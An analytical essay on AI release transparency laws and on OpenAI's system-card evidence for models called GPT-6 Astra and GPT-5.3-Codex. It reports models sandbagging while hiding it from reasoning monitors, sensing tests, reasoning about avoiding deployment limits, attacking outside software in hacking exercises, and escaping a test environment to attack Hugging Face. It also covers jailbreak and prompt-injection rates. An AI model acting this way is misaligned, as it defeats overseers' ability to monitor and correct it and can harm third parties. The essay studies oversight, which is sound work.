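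Developers have to tell the public much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the risk results and safeguards at a high level, but it need not give the reasons for proceeding, so the public might learn that a company rated a risk as acceptable without learning why. A company can skip the summary if its model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

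The Code is also hard to reconcile with a lesser-evil defence. Signatories may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable, so a company that considered its model unacceptably dangerous could not release it merely because a rival's would be worse. But companies write their own criteria for acceptable risk, and one that believes the replacement argument could try to include it in its criteria. It would then have to justify those criteria to the AI Office.

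Officials can challenge such reasoning. Since August 2026, they have been able to demand documents, evaluate models themselves and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). They need enough expert staff to do this well. When the Commission published the Code in 2025, the experts who had led work on the chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

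Martino Lena thinks the AI Office will still miss some important decisions, because companies can present value judgments as technical methods. For example, when OpenAI tested what its GPT-6 Astra model could do, it counted refusals as successes. This guards against underestimating a model that can do something dangerous but declines to, though it may also exaggerate the model's abilities. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible, and OpenAI disclosed it to some extent, but did not identify it in the system card as a choice about which error to prefer. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies have to make such judgments. Companies would explain what they decided at each point, and officials could compare their answers.

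That would make the reports easier to compare. It would not by itself let the public read them.

### A federal framework that the public cannot read

The US government also has a framework for evaluating which frontier models companies can release, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* by the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026). Almost nobody outside the government and the companies knows what it contains. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for them.

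In September 2026 the government released 132 pages with nearly all the substance blacked out. Marcus could learn little from them except that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, said it would keep pressing for the framework and expected to agree on a schedule for releasing more records "very soon".

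Some of this secrecy may be reasonable. If the framework includes questions for testing whether a model can help build a weapon, publishing them could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. That does not justify concealing who makes the decision, how much risk is too much, or whether a company can appeal. The framework also fails Gutmann and Thompson's test, because the policy itself is secret.

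The secrecy also makes federal approval hard to interpret. A developer might truthfully announce that the government had evaluated its model and raised no objection. But outsiders would not know whether officials had tested the model for everything that worried them or only for its usefulness in cyberattacks, or whether they had considered a delay. Outsiders would therefore learn much less from such an approval than they did from the British confirmation of the cryptography findings.

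Federal law and federal contracts could also limit what California can require developers to disclose. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A company with a confidential government contract might therefore argue that it cannot disclose something the state would otherwise require.

### Does any rule require the reasons for a release?

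Only the EU's rules require a developer to explain why it went ahead with a particular model, and the explanation goes to officials. The three state laws, including California's, require a general account of how the company makes such decisions, and a public justification when it materially changes its framework for releasing models.

None of the rules requires companies to list the alternatives they rejected. The closest is a duty under the EU Code to keep track of "key decisions" about risk and show them to the AI Office on request. If a company wrote down why it rejected a two-month delay, the AI Office might find out by asking.

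None of the rules requires a developer to state its assumptions about rivals, either. In the EU model report, a developer must explain whether its model materially changes the "systemic risk landscape", but the Code's examples are technical changes, such as a new design that makes training much more efficient, rather than competitors' reactions. A company could answer in full without estimating whether its launch would make a rival's more or less likely.

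The table shows who must receive each kind of information once all the state laws are in force. "Nobody" means the rules do not require the company to disclose the information.

| Item | Public | Regulator only | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | California, New York, Illinois; EU in summary, if necessary | EU, in full | |
| Summary of risk results at launch | California, New York, Illinois; EU, if necessary | | |
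| Full test results and sample outputs | | EU | California, New York, Illinois |
| Risks of internal use | | California, New York and Illinois, in summary; EU, if the model is also on the market | |
| Passages redacted from published documents | | EU | California, New York; in Illinois the auditor sees them |
| Yearly audit of compliance | Illinois, with redactions | | California, New York, EU |
| **Reasons for releasing the model** | | EU | California, New York, Illinois |
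| **Alternatives rejected** | | | All four |
| **Assumptions about rivals** | | | All four |

Companies can promise more than the law demands, as Anthropic does in its scaling policy when it sets rules for disclosing what it knows about competitors. Breaking such a promise can lead to a penalty if it is in the framework the company publishes under SB 53, but a promise in a separate voluntary policy carries no such penalty. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their most demanding promises out of the SB 53 framework, or to word them loosely.

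### Can California verify what it trusts?

Supporters of SB 53 call its approach "trust but verify". The phrase comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which an expert group wrote for the governor in 2025. When Newsom signed the bill, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that lawmakers had adopted the report's main ideas. The fullest recent defence of the approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which a large team led by Scott Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

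One argument for SB 53 is that detailed AI rules may soon become useless or harmful because the technology changes so fast, while a government that waits for better evidence may act too late. The law therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules. The law's first year gave some support to this view. Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission, and a fixed list of tests written into law in 2025 might have missed some of these dangers.

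Critics correctly object that SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance. It doesn't require a state body or independent auditor to test a model, inspect a company or compare a published summary with the full results, so a careful company and one that hides its mistakes well could send the state very similar paperwork. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks its framework but first has to find out about it, most likely from an employee, an incident or a contradiction in the company's own documents.

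Ziosi and the other Carnegie authors partly agree. They see SB 53 as a first step that will produce evidence for later ones, and they want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. That is a fair defence of passing the law, but it is less helpful to someone who has to judge a release this year, before the stronger system exists.

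Finding independent people to do the verifying is also a problem. By the time Carnegie published the report, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic, an adviser had moved to OpenAI, and another author had joined the Office of Emergency Services, which helps carry out the law. Carnegie disclosed these moves, and all three people had finished their work on the report before they left. Still, the companies, the regulator and the researchers who advise it all come from the same small group of experts. An auditor can easily avoid owning shares in a developer, but it would have more trouble avoiding staff who used to work for one or hope to.

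Illinois responds most directly to the critics, since it keeps California's flexible frameworks and adds a yearly audit. Because three large states now impose similar rules, Davis Wright Tremaine expects companies to treat them as a national standard, so audits in Illinois could benefit people everywhere. The audits would make it harder for a company to claim falsely that it followed its framework. But to judge a lesser-evil defence, an auditor would also need to ask why the company thought a rival was close and what the consequences of a delay would have been, and the Illinois law does not require the audit to cover either question.

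## What do published evaluation results show about a release decision?

None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public why it released a particular model, so outsiders mostly have to infer the reasons from the test results in its system card. There are several steps between a test score and a release decision.

1. Testers choose something to measure, often a safer stand-in for the dangerous ability.
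2. They try to draw out the model's best performance.
3. They compare the score with a threshold.
4. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and tests those too.
5. Someone estimates the risk that remains.
6. Someone with authority decides whether to accept it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a lot about the first four steps but very little about the last two. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework and one no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI released Astra widely two days later.

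### Counting refusals as correct answers

One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that people usually gain only through laboratory work. OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a sign that a model might help a novice make a known biological weapon. Astra answered 38 questions correctly, a score of 63.33%. OpenAI also counted as correct 16 questions that Astra had refused to answer or had answered only in part, which raised the score to 90%.

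The result therefore depends on the 16 questions Astra did not attempt. It would have reached the threshold by answering 10 of them correctly. Guessing among the four options would have given it about four more correct answers, for a total score of 70%. If it had answered the 16 as accurately as the 44 it attempted, it would have scored about 86%.

This is the rule that Martino Lena found defensible, and because OpenAI publishes both figures, readers can redo the calculation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks and tested Astra before launch, instead leaves out refused questions. On what appears to be the same set of virology questions, OpenAI's two figures were 55.78% and 63.11%, and SecureBio's was 57.8%.

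Without the adjustment, Astra would have passed two of OpenAI's four tests at this level instead of three. OpenAI treated the model as "High" for biology as a precaution, although it suspects that two of the tests Astra passed have become too easy to be informative. A company that wanted a lower rating could report only the unadjusted scores, and a reader comparing two system cards might not notice that the companies had counted refusals differently.

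### Where the thresholds come from

OpenAI uses four harder tests to judge whether a model could help an expert create a new biological threat. Astra fell below the threshold on all of them, so OpenAI did not rate it "Critical" for biology. In one test, the model had to predict how well proteins from three little-studied bat coronaviruses would get into cells, and OpenAI checked the predictions against unpublished laboratory results. The best score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.75, and came from a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals.

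OpenAI admits that setting this threshold was "difficult". It settled on 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored so far below it that a modest change would have made no difference. But on another test, predicting whether variants of a virus shell would assemble properly, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If the experts had recommended 0.5, Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would both have met that threshold.

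How much a low score shows also depends on how hard the testers tried to get a high one. In a test that OpenAI has now retired, models had to pick which of five similar proteins would bind to a target. Sol scored 7.6%, while Astra scored zero. Refusals probably don't explain Astra's zero, because the helpful-only version scored zero too. Some interim versions of the model had also inferred from a setting whose name included "single_true" that only one candidate was right. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for dropping the test. An outsider who saw only the scores could not have known about the leak.

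For cybersecurity, OpenAI had more direct evidence. Its experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without advising it how. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours. When a model performs the dangerous task itself, nobody has to argue about whether the test was a good stand-in for that task or whether the testers tried hard enough.

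Astra's "Critical" rating took some judgment. Irregular, an outside security lab, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, up from 34 for Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of "Critical" refers to hardened systems, so the rating depends partly on how much protection a target needs to count as hardened, and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

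### What the safeguards stop

Astra's ratings meant that it needed safeguards. The published evidence that they work is extensive, but the figures are hard to combine.

In OpenAI's test of Astra's training, the model responded safely to 99.8% of the most dangerous biology requests. When SecureBio tested a version with safeguards, the model refused only 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two organisations used different requests and graded the answers differently, so both figures can be right. A reader can't tell which figure better predicts how Astra would respond to a real attacker.

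Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's test of hidden instructions, such as a command planted in a web page the model reads. If each attempt has a 0.21% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 15 times succeeds about 3% of the time. The security company Gray Swan ran a different set of attacks and estimated a success rate of 8.5% over 15 attempts. That is much lower than Sol's 27.0%, but less reassuring than the 99.79% figure.

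The safeguards also vary with the user. OpenAI lets approved security professionals do more with Astra through its Daybreak Blue programme, because defenders sometimes need to write an attack to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. For these users, safety depends much more on how well OpenAI checks who they are and whether anyone can steal their accounts.

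Another safeguard monitors Astra itself for misbehaviour. It can pause a conversation, but because it runs while Astra is working, Astra may do something harmful first. For some requests from software developers, the safeguard can send an alert but cannot pause the work automatically.

OpenAI names three disasters it considered: an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system. It does not publish an estimate of how likely any of them is with the safeguards in place. The card summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI keeps the full report private because it includes details that could help attackers, among other things. Outsiders can therefore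 read the decision and much of the evidence, but they cannot see how the leadership reached that decision from the evidence.

### Less visible reasoning, but still released

OpenAI checks on Astra partly by having another model read its step-by-step reasoning. This works much less well with Astra than it did with Sol. Astra writes shorter reasoning and more often leaves out the evidence that a monitor needs. It can also control what it writes in its reasoning. In one test, experimenters asked both models to write their reasoning in odd ways, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was of medium length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

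In a more worrying experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide it. A monitor that read their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time but Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably."

The case for rating Astra below "Critical" in biology rests on low scores, which are weaker evidence if the model could have hidden its ability. OpenAI had to tell Astra to underperform in the experiment, and nothing in the card suggests that it deliberately underperformed in the biology tests. This would be more reassuring if the monitors were better at catching deliberate underperformance.

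Some results from the same experiments were encouraging. Astra could not hide its work on mathematics problems hard enough to require written reasoning. Monitors that saw both Astra's actions and its reasoning did much better than those that saw only its reasoning. In one set of sabotage tasks, a sensitive monitor with access to everything caught almost every attempt, although OpenAI's production system sometimes did not give these attempts a high enough priority to alert the security team.

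OpenAI released Astra, writing that it was "confident in still deploying" the model because its alignment tests found Astra more likely than Sol to respect restrictions. Much of the evidence for this comes from a simulation in which OpenAI gave both models 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

However, the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning had become less informative. Astra also showed signs of knowing it was in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it misses cases where a model suspects a test and doesn't write this down. Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in about half of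 its samples when Astra was reasoning at maximum effort. It did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its own brief tests as substantial evidence either way.

Other results don't depend on written reasoning. OpenAI planted a decoy system near some extremely difficult hacking problems to see whether models would attack it as a shortcut. Sol did so in 55.4% of attempts and Astra never did. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra behaved worse in simulated hacking exercises that left internet access open. It attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled that out. Astra may have realised that these exercises were simulations, which would make the result less alarming.

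On balance, the published tests support the claim that Astra behaves better than Sol, but they don't settle whether releasing it was safe. If Astra misbehaves half as often per task and people give it twice as many tasks, the total amount of misbehavior stays the same. Astra is also far better at hacking, so one serious failure could do more damage. OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it does not say what the limit is.

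### Results, judgements and value choices

The card mixes measurements, judgements and value choices, and outsiders need different things to challenge each. Another tester could check a measurement by repeating it. Other experts may reasonably disagree with a judgement, because it goes beyond the measurements. A value choice depends on which mistakes seem worse, and expertise in AI gives nobody special authority over that.

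| Statement, paraphrased | Kind | How an outsider could challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Astra answered 63.33% of the know-how questions correctly | Result | Repeat the test |
| Refusals should count as correct answers | Value choice | Argue about whether overrating or underrating a model is worse |
| A score of 0.75 on the coronavirus test would suggest "Critical" ability | Judgement | Ask other experts |
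| Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's | Result | Try other tasks and monitors |
| Astra can hide misbehaviour mainly on tasks that need little reasoning | Judgement | Look for a harder task on which it can |
| Better alignment is reason enough to release Astra despite weaker monitoring | Judgement and value choice | Test alignment without relying on written reasoning, and argue about how much monitoring to give up |
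| The safeguards are sufficient for a public launch | Judgement and value choice | Compare the remaining risk with the company's standard, if OpenAI published both |

The public list of value judgements that Martino Lena proposed would help most with the last two rows. OpenAI explains its treatment of refusals in several places and gives the scores both ways. Its decision to accept weaker monitoring mattered more to the launch, but OpenAI justifies it in only one sentence, which it repeats almost word for word. The list could include a standard entry in which every developer states how much monitoring it is prepared to lose and what evidence would make it stop.

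### How much of a lesser-evil defence does the card support?

OpenAI claims in the card that its safeguards are sufficient. It does not argue that releasing Astra was the lesser evil, and if the safeguards are sufficient, it doesn't need to. But someone who doubts that they are might still ask whether releasing Astra was better than holding it back.

OpenAI gives an incomplete argument for premise 1, that holding back would allow serious harm. It writes that advanced hacking abilities are spreading, so defenders need to find and fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. It doesn't say which rivals are close to a model like Astra, or how soon attackers might have one.

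The evidence for premise 2, that the release reduces the harm, is mixed. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws, but so did Sol, so Astra gave defenders nothing new on that test. Astra did better than Sol on simulated attacks that organisations authorise to test their own defences, with a completion rate of 76.9% compared with 66%. It also found previously unknown flaws in the browser and the operating system, which OpenAI reported to the maintainers. That was a benefit, but it came from OpenAI's own testing and didn't require a public launch.

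This makes premise 4, that no safer option would do nearly as well, the hardest to accept. OpenAI could have given Astra only to approved defenders, or waited while it tried to make the model's reasoning easier to monitor. It did take some intermediate steps. It gave staff restricted access before wider internal use, paused internal work that did not meet its new safety rules, and started Daybreak with a limited set of organisations. But the card has no comparison between the public launch and a launch for defenders alone.

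The test results are most useful for premise 3, that the harm prevented clearly outweighs the harm risked, because they help show how large the risk is. They provide little evidence about the size of the benefit. For premise 5, on the moral limits to exposing people to risk, it matters that OpenAI's leadership made the decision. Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body, tested the model, but OpenAI does not describe the institute as having any say in the release.

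### What a safety case would add

A system card is organised by test, so readers have to work out which results matter to the decision. A safety case starts from its conclusion, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as the claim that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer then breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each.

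Part of a safety case for Astra might look like this:

- **Main claim:** with its safeguards, a public launch of Astra keeps the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack below a stated level.
  - Ordinary users cannot get enough help to carry out such an attack. The evidence is that four outside teams looked for ways around the safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. This assumes that real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers.
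  - Approved users will not carry one out. The evidence is OpenAI's vetting and account security. This assumes that criminals rarely get approval or take over an approved account.
  - Astra will not start one by itself. The evidence is the alignment tests and the monitoring. This assumes that Astra behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test.

When the argument is written out like this, the decline in monitoring clearly weakens the third branch, and OpenAI would have to explain what makes up for it. In the card, OpenAI answers that alignment is the main protection and monitoring is an extra layer. A good reviewer would then ask how far the alignment results themselves depend on reading the model's reasoning, and would expect to find the answer in the same branch. To make the main claim, OpenAI would also have to state how much risk it was willing to accept.

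A company can still write a one-sided safety case, since it picks the evidence and wants to reach the conclusion. A complete argument that a model is "acceptably safe" would also not cover a lesser-evil defence, because it need not mention rivals or rejected options. A developer that relies on rivals or rejected options in its defence should add branches about them to the safety case, for example a claim that a launch limited to defenders would have prevented much less harm.

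OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity. Its September 2026 guidelines for training cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before release. These reviews could improve the company's decisions even if outsiders never read them. But an unpublished safety case would leave the public with the same problem as the unpublished Safeguards Report. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to consider using safety cases to check compliance with future rules, and to encourage companies to write and share them.

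### Could publishing more make things worse?

Some of what OpenAI withheld about Astra would be dangerous to publish. It wrote three detailed biological attack scenarios for testing its safeguards and showed them only to selected outsiders. It also didn't name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because many users may not have installed a fix. These are good reasons, but they don't apply to the whole argument for the release, since publishing OpenAI's standard for acceptable risk wouldn't help anyone carry out a biological attack or a cyberattack.

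Publishing a test can make it less useful. OpenAI found that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to exploit known software flaws, but suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then exploited a different one from memory. OpenAI built a private version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Companies might also train their models to do well on the tests the public watches. An outside tester could avoid both problems by keeping the questions secret, as in the earlier example of the weapons filter, and publishing the scoring rule with the result.

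Readers can also miss things in long documents. The Astra card, as later expanded, has more than 70 figures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is much shorter and candidly reports that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. It also says Astra is better aligned than Sol, but it doesn't mention that the model often suspects it is being tested, a finding reported in the card. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the card that an absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Another hundred pages of results would not have helped someone who read only the overview. A paragraph on how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept, how close Astra came to exceeding it, and why the company didn't wait would have been more useful.

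## Can outsiders tell whether a developer kept its own safety rules?

Outsiders cannot see how much risk OpenAI accepted when it released Astra, but they can ask the narrower question of whether the company followed its own safety framework. Compliance with the framework is separate from justification, which depends on whether the company had good enough reasons for the release, and a release can have one without the other.

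A developer whose framework requires only one easy test can run the test, publish the score and release a model that endangers thousands of people. The release complies with the framework, but the framework is too weak to justify it. Conversely, suppose a framework requires 30 days of testing, and on day 20 criminals start exploiting a flaw in hospital software that only the new model can repair. Giving the model to the hospitals' security staff early would break the rule but might still be the lesser evil.

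Compliance still matters because a company usually writes its rules before it knows how much a particular launch is worth, so a breach may mean that commercial pressure changed its mind. California can also penalise a large developer under SB 53 for breaking its published framework. Compliance looks easier to check than whether a release was justified, because an outsider can compare the company's rules with what it did. In 2026 critics tried this twice with OpenAI, and neither attempt produced a clear answer.

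### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company was not certain the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's three hacking tests. In simulated networks, the model completed 80% of the attack scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor.

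OpenAI added safeguards against misuse, including a monitor for dangerous requests and identity checks for some heavy users. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, then claimed that OpenAI's framework also required safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The group argued that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by launching without them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

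The dispute is about a table in the *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published in April 2025. For each capability level, one column describes the risk and another lists the safeguards. At "High" in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and lists no further condition. One danger in the risk column is that attackers could do more damage. The other is that a model could get around OpenAI's own controls, and the sentence about it begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

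The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally. OpenAI reads the two columns together, so a "High" model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy. The company wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

There is some case for OpenAI's reading, since the framework calls the safeguards "risk-specific" and there is little point in guarding against something a model cannot do. Before the dispute began, a post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had concluded that a "High" cybersecurity rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, was less charitable to OpenAI, writing that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

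Another part of the framework gives Midas a better argument. It lists claims OpenAI could use to show that it has dealt with the risk from a misaligned model. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", and the suggested evidence is tests showing that the model cannot act alone in the way OpenAI fears. So one way for OpenAI to satisfy the requirement is to demonstrate that the model lacks autonomy. In February, OpenAI instead used a lack of autonomy as a reason why the requirement did not apply.

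Midas's reading puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which needs the safeguards unless it can show that the model lacks autonomy. Under its own reading, OpenAI needs them only once there is evidence of autonomy.

### What the public evidence could settle

OpenAI had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it could not have shown much about whether the model had it. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of computer tasks, and on the judgment of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. It was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated it as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous.

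The signs in the system card are mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks in one of Irregular's tests, and in Irregular's other challenges it often asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions. Apollo Research found that the model sometimes did badly on purpose in tests of its knowledge, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding limits on its deployment. Apollo also found that the model had a strong ability to sabotage AI research. It warned that its results may weaken safety arguments based on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument about autonomy was one of these.

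| Question | Public evidence | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI treat the model as "High" in cybersecurity? | OpenAI says so | Yes |
| Was its internal monitoring good enough to count as a misalignment safeguard? | OpenAI says the monitoring checked actions only afterwards and was not adequate for this purpose | Yes, it was not |
| Was internal use "large-scale"? | OpenAI describes a large monitoring system for its staff's use of Codex, but the framework does not define the term | Probably |
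| Did the model lack long-range autonomy? | Substitute tests and OpenAI's own judgment | No |
| Did the requirement apply to a model without it? | The wording favours Midas, but no authority has ruled | No |

Confidential records could help with the last two rows. Drafts of the framework might show what OpenAI meant in 2025, and messages from the weeks before the launch might show when its staff first adopted the narrower reading. If they adopted it only after learning that the model had passed the hacking thresholds, that reading would look much more like an excuse.

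No official has said publicly whether OpenAI followed its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex. In February, California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November he sued OpenAI over its models' later attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but he brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. SB 53 did not cover the attack, and *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls that a mistake. The lawsuit may therefore never settle what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

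In the complaint, the state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general and would keep sharing information (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the state's account is right, even an official who can demand records has trouble getting them, and a watchdog group cannot demand them at all.

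### Did an OpenAI model reach "Critical"?

The Hugging Face attack in July had already started a second dispute, about whether OpenAI should have stopped developing a model. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable model that had not been released. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, reports that several experts thought the attack met OpenAI's definition of "Critical". At that level, OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" until it has specified good enough safeguards and security standards.

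A model can meet the definition in either of two ways:

- without human help, it finds previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them;
- given only a general goal, it devises and carries out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the models qualified on a plain reading because they had worked independently over a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. But he conceded that the words "all severity levels" left room for doubt, since OpenAI could say that the attack did not include the most severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core.

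That objection affects only the first route. For the second, outsiders would have to decide whether the strategy was new and whether the targets were well defended. The attorney general's complaint calls OpenAI's test environment "flawed and exploitable". If so, the models' escape is weaker evidence that they had reached "Critical" but stronger evidence that OpenAI was careless.

When Nolan asked whether the models had met the definition, OpenAI did not answer directly, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed its previous models, including Sol, as "High" but could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. The post does not name the unreleased model that did take part, or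 explain why the attack fell short of the definition.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed that it had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run, while some Astra training continued under stricter controls.

Whether this complied with the framework is again debatable. OpenAI can argue that "cannot rule out" does not mean the threshold has been reached, and that a halt need last only until it has specified its new standards. Critics can answer that in February "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to apply its "High" safeguards. They can add that OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became "Critical", but was still planning the revision on 18 August.

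Johnston also used the July attack to make a new argument about February. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so he said they clearly had long-range autonomy and needed the misalignment safeguards even on OpenAI's reading. This argument is stronger against Sol, which OpenAI had rated "High", than against GPT-5.3-Codex, because the attack doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools. The company could still reply that a test run is not "large-scale internal deployment", another term the framework leaves undefined.

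### What outside ratings measure

Some organisations compare many companies' safety rules instead of investigating one release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a company can contest any of them.

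Stelling and colleagues scored twelve AI companies. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so all twelve could have done better, even if it may be unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether companies have kept them.

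The main rule in OpenAI's framework is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Before GPT-5.3-Codex launched, OpenAI's testers found six complete "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably got past one of the main safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, partly because it expected other safeguards to catch people who used such methods. That may have been a sound decision, but the rule was too vague for anyone to show that OpenAI had broken it. Midas could accuse OpenAI of a breach only because the misalignment requirement was more specific.

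A framework's score mostly measures how much the company has promised. A company with a detailed framework may face more accusations of breaking its rules than one that promises little, even if it behaves better, because critics have more commitments to check.

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

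| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

Both studies put Anthropic first, but they graded different rules, because Stelling and colleagues published their scores before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the Hugging Face attack. One of its seven reviewers founded Encode, whose general counsel criticised OpenAI in both disputes. The grades may still be right, and averaging seven reviewers' grades limits any one person's influence, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check how much the reviewers disagreed.

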